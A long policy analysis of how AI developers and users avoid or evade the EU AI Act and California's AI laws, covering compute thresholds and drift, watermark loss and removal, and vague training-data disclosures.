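The remaining tier covers categories that carry heavier duties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have extra obligations, including notifying the Commission, and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. To avoid these obligations, a developer could train a large model, use its output to teach a smaller one that performs nearly as well, and release only the smaller one. Yew and colleagues count this technique, called distillation, as a form of "FLOP-gaming" (a FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic). The Act also takes capabilities into account, so a developer could report only the benchmarks on which its model looks unremarkable.

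Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they reason mostly from precedent. Because the Act was so new, they found little documented avoidance and turned to cases such as the seed producers who bred crops with radiation and chemicals to stay outside the EU's rules on genetic modification. They also note that the courts may yet rule out some of the strategies. Their taxonomy is therefore good evidence of what firms could do and why they might benefit, but not of how many firms do it.

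### Hard cases at the boundary

A news site that publishes an AI-written article about a new tax on second homes must label it unless a human has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that a wholly AI-written article can therefore appear without a label as long as a named human signs it off. But the Commission says the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, and readers must be able to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the exemption lapses. An article that one AI system writes and another reviews, with a human correcting only the grammar, needs a label.

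On this reading, a publisher who skips the review is evading the rule rather than avoiding it. A publisher who does review the article is doing neither, because lawmakers deliberately accepted an accountable publisher in place of a label. The page looks the same however long the editor spent on it, so an authority would have to ask for evidence of the editor's work. Novels and most advertising copy fall outside the labelling duty because they do not inform the public on matters of public interest, although the Commission considers advertising with claims about, for example, health or sustainability to be covered.

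The provider of a writing assistant must mark rewrites that change style, structure and meaning, but needn't mark minor polishing. If a tool does both, the exemption covers only the minor changes. A provider might be tempted to present generation as editing, but an essay produced from three bullet points is generated text, even if the user clicked "tidy up" to get it. Sorting outputs this way is laborious. According to Stan, Anthropic doesn't try, and the watermark in Claude's text also ends up on writing that the model has only proofread.

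According to a summary by the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines of May 2026 would have required a mark on translations and on colourised black-and-white pictures. The final text of July exempts both. This spares translation services from adding marks that would have told readers little, but it also opens a gap. Anyone can run an AI-written article through a different company's translation tool, and that company has no duty to mark the result.

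Satire is of limited use for avoiding the rules, because it still requires a disclosure, though a discreet one. An AI image of a minister asleep at a summit can carry a small notice if the style, the setting and the audience's expectations make the joke evident. The Commission wants the ordinary label if the nature of the image is unclear, and it treats an image that is both informative and creative as informative. The rule is weaker once other people share the image. A deployer has to consider only the audience it can reasonably foresee, so an image that was plainly a joke on a satirical site can appear without its context in a stranger's feed, and the private person who copied it there has no duty under the Act.

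The Act reaches foreign providers when people use their output in the EU, but the Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough to trigger the duties. A company in Singapore might run a video generator, block European internet addresses and forbid European use in its terms. If a user in Spain disguises her location and posts a clip, the company probably has no duty to mark it. If the company also advertises in Spanish and accepts payment from Spanish customers, it could hardly call such use unforeseeable.

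A company that really gives up its European customers is not avoiding the rules. Yew and colleagues are more worried about companies that want to keep those customers without taking on the duties. Such a company could keep its AI system abroad, have a person or a conventional program there turn the output into a decision, and send only the decision to Europe. That might work for a system that ranks job applicants, but it is much less promising for pictures and video, because the viewer has to receive the output itself. The Commission also treats a foreign business that posts a deepfake on the open internet as having foreseen that Europeans would see it.

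### Clustering below a threshold

A provider whose image generator has 980,000 monthly users has some reason to stay below one million, where California's AI Transparency Act begins to apply, because a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million at $5,000 a day. But turning customers away to avoid marking their pictures would make little sense, because the marks cost little compared with what the customers are worth. The provider would do better to split the service between two brands or find a favourable way of counting visitors, especially as the act does not specify a method. California's frontier-developer law is harder to avoid by splitting a business, because its $500 million revenue threshold covers a developer together with its affiliates, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes.

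AI companies do not publish audited user numbers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether providers cluster below a size threshold. Finance has better data, for example on companies subject to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act required American companies with a public float of $75 million or more to assess their internal financial controls and pay an auditor to examine them, while smaller companies received repeated postponements. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, and companies measure it on one day a year.

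Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) compared companies below the $75 million threshold with larger ones, before and after the law. Relative to the larger companies, those below the threshold began to invest less, pay out more cash to shareholders and reduce the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of these changes tend to keep the float down, and some are bad for the business. Other changes that mainly affected small companies could account for part of the difference.

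Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later looked for companies clustering just below several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. Their method relies on the idea that, without a threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly with size. Suppose the counts at sizes further from a threshold imply 100 companies just below it and 95 just above, but the actual numbers are 130 and 65. Then about 30 companies have probably kept themselves small to stay below it. The method can also be used to estimate what the rules cost, because a company that gives up $3 million of value to stay below a threshold must expect the rules above it to cost at least that much.

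"Regulatory Costs of Being Public: Evidence from Bunching Estimation" finds significant clustering of American listed companies around regulatory size thresholds, a sign that some were avoiding the rules. It estimates that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value, but finds that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

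Some banks similarly stayed just below the thresholds in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which tied some duties to a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank faced caps on its debit-card fees, supervision by a new consumer agency and annual stress tests. Much stricter supervision began at $50 billion. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the number of banks just below the thresholds to infer what the rules cost. They estimated that the costs were substantial but well below the banks' own estimates, which is a reason to discount firms' claims about the burden of rules they are lobbying against. In 2018 Congress raised the upper threshold to $250 billion for most purposes.

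These results apply only partly to AI. A company can plan its float or assets, and crossing a financial threshold brings a large fixed cost. User numbers are harder to control and marking AI content costs less, so I expect less clustering at a million users than at $75 million of float. Computing power seems closer to the financial cases, because a developer chooses roughly how much to use before training begins.

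### Computing thresholds and drift

Duties for the most powerful models depend heavily on how much computing went into them, but California and the EU set different thresholds and differ slightly in what computing they count.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What counts | Another way to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier models | Over 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | None |
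| EU, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 | Work that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic training data | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision |
| EU, all general-purpose models | About 10^23, as a guide | Same | The legal test is how general the model is |
| California, training data | None | Not applicable | Any generative system offered to Californians |

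California's law counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have stopped the first run just below the threshold and done the rest of the training afterwards.

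On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure covers reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training run, which makes it close to what California counts.

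Most of this year's Claude models thus appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, so the state would not require release reports for them. Nothing else in the law covers them, because the revenue threshold only adds duties for developers that the computing threshold already covers. A commenter on the same forum post thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and must provide the reports and the safety framework for those models.

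The EU applies similar safety rules to some models that fall below California's threshold. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can give a smaller model the same classification based on its capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models below either threshold must still publish a summary of the training data, as California's separate training-data law also requires.

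None of this proves that Anthropic was trying to avoid the rules, because drift, in which the statute's threshold goes out of date, would look much the same from outside. A regulator who mistakes drift for avoidance will look for a culprit and tighten enforcement when the problem is the outdated threshold.

The timing suggests drift rather than deliberate avoidance. In March 2025 Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. California's governor did not sign the frontier law until that September. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, which suggests that it did not then plan to stay below the threshold. Computing is expensive, so developers have a reason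 to use less of it when they can get the same result, even without a law.

The financial studies suggest another test. If developers were avoiding the threshold, their models should cluster just below 10^26, whereas drift should scatter them. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less", which points to drift, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one company that gave no figures for individual models. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot draw the kind of chart that Ewens and his colleagues drew for listed companies.

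*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has also proposed since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that McCandlish expects this to affect the company more than most. He also said that the 10^26 threshold had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. The proposal has little effect on Anthropic until a legislature adopts it, but firms that profit from a gap do not usually ask to have it closed.

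Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 10^26 / 3^t after t years. That is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and soon afterwards it would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) predicted that efficiency gains would gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, and recommended using such thresholds only as an initial filter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticised nearly every major AI regulation for assuming that ever larger initial training runs were the main source of progress. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged part of the problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further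 legislation. It did not mention the case Kaplan described, in which a large company's models are at the frontier but still below the threshold.

Drift can also reduce what a developer loses by avoiding the rules. When staying under 10^26 meant releasing a noticeably weaker model, a developer had to weigh the lost customers against the cost of a safety report. As the difference in quality shrinks, even a modest saving on compliance may justify staying under the threshold, and the developer may be able to do so through accounting alone. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out substantial parts of their work if the counting rules let them ignore discarded training branches or count only a single end-to-end run. Distillation raises a similar question. The EU's recital counts the computing used to make synthetic training data, but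 it does not specify whether the computing that trained a much larger teacher model also counts toward the small model's total.

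## Marks and labels that are removed or lost

Even when a mandate applies and the provider obeys it, the mark may be gone before anyone looks for it. Suppose the generator that made the hotel's terrace picture in Porto signed the file and put a watermark in the pixels. A platform may then drop the metadata during upload, and somebody may erase the watermark on purpose, so a guest who finds the picture a month later may detect neither. Another hotel may have used a generator that never marks anything, and some genuine photographs carry marks that suggest AI made them. All of these problems weaken the rule, but only some of them are avoidance.

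### Ordinary handling

Provenance metadata is stored in the image file alongside the picture, so a screenshot, which creates a new file, does not include it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) that social media platforms also often delete metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself, although compression and cropping can weaken it. OpenAI recommends using both where possible, because the watermark may last longer but usually gives less context than the metadata.

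The Washington Post tested what platforms do with the metadata, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Its reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that the file carried signed metadata naming Sora, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the metadata or let users see it, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-made. This suggests that deleting the metadata was normal practice, although a test with one clip cannot give a failure rate.

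Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has audited how often platforms label AI-made content. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. For the second audit, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that did not improve.

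Some of these failures happened even though the file still contained the mark. Meta AI marks its images as AI-made in a standard metadata field, and IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of them, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Labelling therefore depended on whether a platform looked for the kind of mark that the generator used.

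Indicator's test was also easier than real life because it used only tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output. In 2025 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined search results on TikTok and Instagram. TikTok had labelled only about half of the posts with AI-made imagery, and Instagram had labelled three of thirteen (23%). The researchers did not make these posts themselves, so the figures do not separate marks that were lost from marks that never existed. The same limitation applies to music. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reports that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose appeared without labels on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube.

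### How much text a watermark needs

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words that fit equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast". SynthID-Text derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words, so marked text agrees with the key a little more often than it would by chance. The key has no effect where only one word fits, as after "Newton's *Principia*".

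Marked text agrees with the key only slightly more often than unmarked text does, so a detector needs a long passage. Suppose that 50% of the words in unmarked text happen to agree with the key, and 57% of the words in marked text do. In a 200-word passage, the expected count is 100 if the text is unmarked and 114 if it is marked, with a standard deviation of about 7. To wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked passages, the detector has to set its threshold at 117. That is above the expected count for marked text, so the detector catches only about 36% of marked passages. In a 1,000-word passage, the expected counts are 500 and 570, the threshold is about 538, and the detector catches 98%.

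More generally, if marked text agrees with the key more often by a margin d (0.07 in this example), then catching nine marked passages in ten at the same false-alarm rate takes about

T = (3.61 / 2d)²

words, where 3.61 is the sum of the two standard scores that the 1% and the nine in ten require. For d = 0.07, that comes to about 665 words. If someone's edits halve the margin, the detector needs four times as many, or about 2,660. An edited passage can therefore still contain the watermark and yet be too short to reveal it.

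Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text because outsiders cannot switch Claude's watermark on and off. They ran it on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which each answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of both models' marked passages at 200 tokens, the Code's threshold for watermarking text, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. Providers may do better with a trained detector, instead of the simple average used in the study, or with a stronger setting that slightly alters the model's word choices.

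The detector did worse on computer code, separating marked from unmarked programs barely better than chance on 364 programming problems. At least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice in what to write. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the EU's marking duty covers code like any other output, and that outsiders cannot tell whether providers mark their code as required. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, however, so the weakness matters for compliance only if the courts decide that the duty covers code.

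### What a mark on Claude's text means

Anthropic has watermarked the text of every Claude model it has launched since 2 August 2026 and has since extended the watermark to many older ones. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has found no durable way to limit it to Europe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a detected mark indicates that Claude may have processed the text, but not necessarily that Claude wrote it. Someone may have written the text and asked Claude to translate it, or may have changed it substantially after Claude produced it.

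When a user asks Claude to correct an email, the model writes the whole email out again, and the watermarking applies to everything the model writes. Stan therefore objects that Anthropic marks grammar corrections, which the law exempts. The objection describes the process correctly but overstates the result. A model copying someone's sentences has almost no choice of words, so the pattern can exist only in the corrections, and Anthropic says these may be too few for the watermark to be detected. A lightly corrected email will probably test as unmarked. But a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, although the Commission exempts translations too.

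A missing mark does not prove that Claude didn't write a passage. The passage may be too short, or someone may have rewritten it or mixed it with other writing. It may come from an older model without the watermark, or from one of six older models whose watermark is unreliable under certain developer settings. Even in the simplest case, a negative result changes the odds only a little. Suppose that Claude wrote half of a set of 200-token passages, that people wrote the rest, and that Claude's detector works as well as the one Nemecek and colleagues tested. The probability that Claude wrote a passage is then about 97% if it tests positive and 38% if it tests negative, compared with 50% before the test.

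Few people can run the test. Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking the signed metadata on files, but the text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities can apply for access, as can some businesses with legal duties of their own. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and used to work at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

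Because of the restriction, outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of how well the watermark works. Nemecek and colleagues note that the company has not published its settings or matched samples of text with and without the watermark, and that independent researchers cannot inspect how it manages its keys. A company that gave each customer a separate key could trace text to that customer without adding anything to the text. Anthropic says its watermark identifies no one, but no outside test could confirm or refute this.

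### Deliberate removal

Under the EU's rules, a private person who strips a watermark from a picture usually breaks no duty, because the marking duty falls on the provider, who has met it. This is avoidance by someone the rule does not cover. But a European hotel that publishes a deepfake and crops out the visible label is evading the rule. China's measures, by contrast, forbid malicious removal.

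Visible marks are the easiest to remove, and some providers let users remove them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found nine image services that put a visible notice on their pictures, five of which let users turn it off with a checkbox or a paid subscription. Third parties also remove marks without the provider's consent. The news site 404 Media reported that websites offering to erase the visible logo from Sora's videos had spread within about a week of the app's launch in autumn 2025.

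Hidden watermarks take more skill to remove, but researchers have managed it in most media. In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks from a set of images with hardly any loss of quality. In 2025, Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, including deliberate attacks and changes much like everyday processing, and none withstood them all. These were experts working on published methods, so their results are an upper limit on what an ordinary user could do at the time.

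Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that a text watermark largely survives light editing, but that paraphrasing or translating the text makes it much harder to detect. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is true if a person did the rewriting. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of its new watermark also showed that editing can weaken it.

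Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than ten thousand people had bookmarked a free program on the code-sharing site GitHub that was advertised as removing Claude's watermark. Nobody had published evidence that it worked. The bookmarks show that many people were at least curious about removal, but they are little evidence of how many watermarks have been removed.

Under Kane's condition for avoidance, people will remove a mark when doing so is less of a burden than keeping it. Most users lose nothing if a detector identifies their holiday poster as AI-generated, so they will leave even a weak watermark in place. A student who faces expulsion or a fraudster using a faked voice has much more to gain and will spend money or effort on a removal method that works. The Code partly allows for this. According to Munch, its signatories promise to make their marks non-removable "to the best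 of their abilities", which leaves room for a determined remover to succeed.

### Tools that never mark

Using a tool that never marks its output is usually simpler than removing a mark. OpenAI worried that users would switch to such tools before any law required watermarks. Willison (2024) quotes a press report on an April 2023 OpenAI survey, in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. OpenAI had a working text watermark but did not release it.

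Rijsbosch and colleagues counted how many image generators marked their pictures before the EU's duty to do so applied. They chose 50 popular services from search results, Apple's app store and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and made at least two pictures with each, one of them an obvious deepfake. They read the documentation and code and checked the pictures for metadata and known watermarks. Nineteen services (38%) used a machine-readable mark, five only in some pictures. Nine services (18%) added a visible notice. The paper's abstract gives 8%, which matches the four services whose users could not turn the notice off.

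| Type of service | Services tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model, reached over the internet | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Another company's model under the service's own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Companies that built both the model and the product nearly always marked their pictures, while most other companies did not. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs publish a watermarking program with some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many of the services that run on those models. A watermark added in a separate step is lost when the company running the model skips that step. Their count could have missed watermarks whose detectors were not public, so their figure of 38% may be slightly too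 low.

The law has since reduced the incentive to switch, because all providers in the EU now have the same duty. OpenAI no longer has to fear that a law-abiding rival will offer Europeans unmarked text. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The 2025 count is therefore a baseline rather than a measure of compliance.

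Some AI-generated text can still go unmarked. OpenAI is adding its watermark to ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and it lets developers who build on its models choose whether to use the watermark. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home for private use probably has no duty to mark anything. Even if every company that hosts an open model complied, checking would be hard. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own key, so that a reader would have to try a hundred detectors to check one post.

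The number of people who have moved is unknown. The business press reported that some users cancelled their Claude subscriptions in protest, and that many of them believed the watermark made the answers worse, especially in code. Nemecek and colleagues tested that belief on their two open models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. The share of programs that worked fell by three percentage points on one model and did not measurably change on the other. If Claude behaves similarly, those users would hardly have noticed the watermark's effect on quality.

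### False marks on authentic content

Detectors sometimes find a mark in human-written text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. OpenAI gave this as a reason for holding back its watermark in 2024, and 69% of the ChatGPT users in its survey expected detection to lead to false accusations. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more marked text. No provider has published its detector's error rates across a large population.

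A label can also mislead when the metadata behind it is accurate. In 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on photographs that people had taken with cameras and retouched with software that recorded some use of AI. The label overstated AI's role in those photographs, and Meta changed it to "AI info" after photographers complained.

Forgery is the hardest of these problems to fix. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study funded by the European Commission, finds that the properties that make a mark last also make it easier to abuse. If someone edits a harmless answer into a vicious one, a watermark that survives heavy editing remains, and the detector attributes the vicious text to the provider. Signed metadata prevents this, but anyone can delete it. False marks could also create a new form of the liar's dividend, since a politician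 could more easily disown a real recording if a detector found a mark in it.

### Built-in limits, and what layers can still do

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, doubt that providers can comply by adding marks to existing systems. In their first example, AI drafts a verdict on a disputed claim from several retrieved sources, and a journalist then revises it. The revisions wear away the watermark, and no existing metadata format can record which source or author contributed what. Their second example is AI-generated data used to train other AI systems. A model trained on marked data may learn the mark as if it were part of the subject. The provider could supply versions with and without marks, at extra cost.

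They identify three gaps from these cases. Marking formats that work across companies cannot represent mixed human and AI work, the law requires "reliable" marking from systems whose output varies from one run to the next, and nobody has said how disclosures should differ for experts and lay readers. They conclude that developers have to design for transparency from the start.

The newsroom example is a weaker objection to the law than it seems. Schmitt and colleagues read the provider's duty as covering both hidden marks and notices for people, but they wrote before the Commission's final guidelines, which make deployers responsible for most of the notices. If a journalist has checked the substance and the publisher takes responsibility, the law does not require a label, so a faded watermark does little harm in that case. Their point about reliability is harder to answer. *Watermarking Large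 Language Models in Europe* (2025) assessed the available methods for marking text against the Act's four criteria and found that none met them all, and Puccetti reached much the same conclusion.

The Commission addresses these losses by combining methods. A draft of the Code, which the newsletter writer mvidmar quotes, stated that "No single active marking technique suffices". The final version pairs signed metadata with watermarks, which helps because they fail in different ways. Suppose that platforms strip the metadata from 90% of pictures and that ordinary handling ruins the watermark in 20%. If the losses are independent, only 18% of pictures lose both. Combining the two protects well against careless handling but much less well against deliberate removal, where this calculation does not hold. Puccetti warns that a forger can delete the metadata and then alter the watermarked text.

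Combining methods is also of little use until people can check for all of them in one place. Puccetti proposes a public verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would look for signed metadata first and, if it found none, pass the text to each provider's detector in turn. A reader would then not need to run the hundred separate searches in Hof's example. The scheme depends on providers volunteering to join, so the verifier would return no result for text from a company that stayed out, just as it would for human writing.

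## Disclosures that meet the letter of the rule

A company that must publish facts about its model writes the disclosure itself, so it can answer every question and still tell the reader very little. This formal compliance counts as avoidance when vague answers satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws on training data fall short in three ways. The laws require disclosures too general for their own goals (the specification gap), nobody checks the disclosures properly (the enforcement gap), and they do little to change what developers do or what the public understands (the impact gap). Companies have now published enough documents under California's and the EU's rules to test all three claims.

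### The same questions, answered by different companies

California's training-data law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the 12 items the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists its sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (generated by AI models). OpenAI gives the size of its datasets as "trillions of tokens" and says it first used them to develop systems in 2021. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems the law covers, which are those released since 2022. OpenAI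 does not explain the date.

Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's client alert, compares this document with Anthropic's, and Shen and colleagues quote Google's.

| Developer | Does the data include copyrighted material? | Does it include personal information? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may, along with public-domain data | Some of it may; OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount |
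| Anthropic | Some public content may be subject to others' rights; some is in the public domain | It may, incidentally, in data from the internet |
| Google | It may; Google uses such material under licence or as the law allows | Some datasets include personal information, consumer statistics or both |

Anthropic's document is the most detailed, and in it the company discloses that it uses its own web crawler. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names any datasets. OpenAI's five paragraphs are so general that they would describe almost any large developer if the company's name and a few dates were changed.

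The EU's form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is harder to answer in a way that meets only the letter of the rule. It asks providers to name large public datasets, their own web crawlers, and the internet domains they scraped most heavily, defined as the top 10% by volume of content.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives a general answer to each of these requests. Asked to list large public datasets, xAI replied that Grok's main source was text, images, audio and video from the internet. Asked for domains, it listed categories such as patent databases, document-sharing platforms and community sites, without naming a domain. It gave the crawler's name as "xAI Web Crawler", but did not say whether website owners could use that name to block it.

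xAI's answer on domains looks more like a breach than avoidance, because the form asks for names in the style of "example.com". The Commission has weakened its own position, however. Its explanatory notice twice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", which a company could cite in defence of a paragraph about types of website. xAI is not alone, either. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had said which websites it crawled.

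The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Its grades use the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). An evaluator applies up to 242 checks, scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives more weight to the important ones. The weighted averages produce one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

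In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four labelled summaries, none from the largest American developers. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness, while the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored 93% and 97%.

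By December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had listed 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI received no grade above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. Six summaries earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from smaller European developers: Pleias, OpenLLM France, Aleph Alpha and the Swiss AI Initiative.

A low grade does not prove a breach, because the method treats optional fields as compulsory. The method also favours developers with simple sources. Bria, an image company that trained its model only on licensed pictures, earned an A for usefulness partly because the form has little to fill in about licensed data.

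### Goals that the questions cannot meet

The EU wants the summaries to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. A food writer who wants to know whether a developer trained on her recipes needs to be able to ask about her own website and get a yes-or-no answer. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and say that no current law requires it. The summary's list of domains would help her only if her site were among the top 10% by volume, which is unlikely for a personal blog. For smaller sites, the Commission only recommends that providers answer questions on request.

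Even honest answers to the EU's form can reveal little. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type, so no provider has to name more than 33 text datasets. A provider that used 50 datasets of equal size, each 2% of the total, would have to name none and could describe them in general terms. The Commission does not, however, allow providers to split a dataset to get below 3%.

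The form asks for the amount of text as one of three bands. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band (over 10 trillion tokens), five in the middle one and none in the lowest. The top band contained both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a small open model from Hugging Face with three billion parameters. Because the answers split almost evenly between two bands, each one carries about one bit of information. Meta, OpenAI and xAI also answered yes to all six questions about kinds of source, so those answers don't distinguish them.

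Full domain lists might not distinguish the large providers either. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the lists would be nearly identical, because these companies all train on more or less the whole public web. But the lists would still help a publisher looking for its own site.

California's law lost much of its detail before it passed. Its early text required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges for the number of data points and added exemptions. Kane counted lobbying as one of the moves that firms make, and here it happened before the law passed. Companies had little need to look for loopholes afterwards because they had helped to write the law's vague wording.

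### Who checks the answers

Supporters of data disclosure often compare it to the nutrition label on food, but Shen and colleagues argue that food labels have a poor record. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

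AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can reliably work out from a model's answers what data it was trained on. A model can be trained on a document and never reproduce it, and it can produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on the company's word, or on a court order to inspect the data.

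California's law also has no penalty clause. It would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, which is difficult to show.

Naming a dataset, by contrast, can be expensive. In the US, statutory damages for copyright infringement normally start at $750 per work. If a developer named a dataset containing 10,000 registered books and a court found that using it infringed copyright, damages would be at least $7.5 million. The penalty for a vague summary would be $30,000 even if California counted all 12 items as separate violations. Vague wording costs almost nothing, so it meets Kane's condition for profitable avoidance, which is that it costs less than it saves.

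The EU has stronger enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines that can exceed €15 million. But it will check whether providers have filled in the form properly, not whether they used a particular work. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance. The office does not appear to have fined any provider yet.

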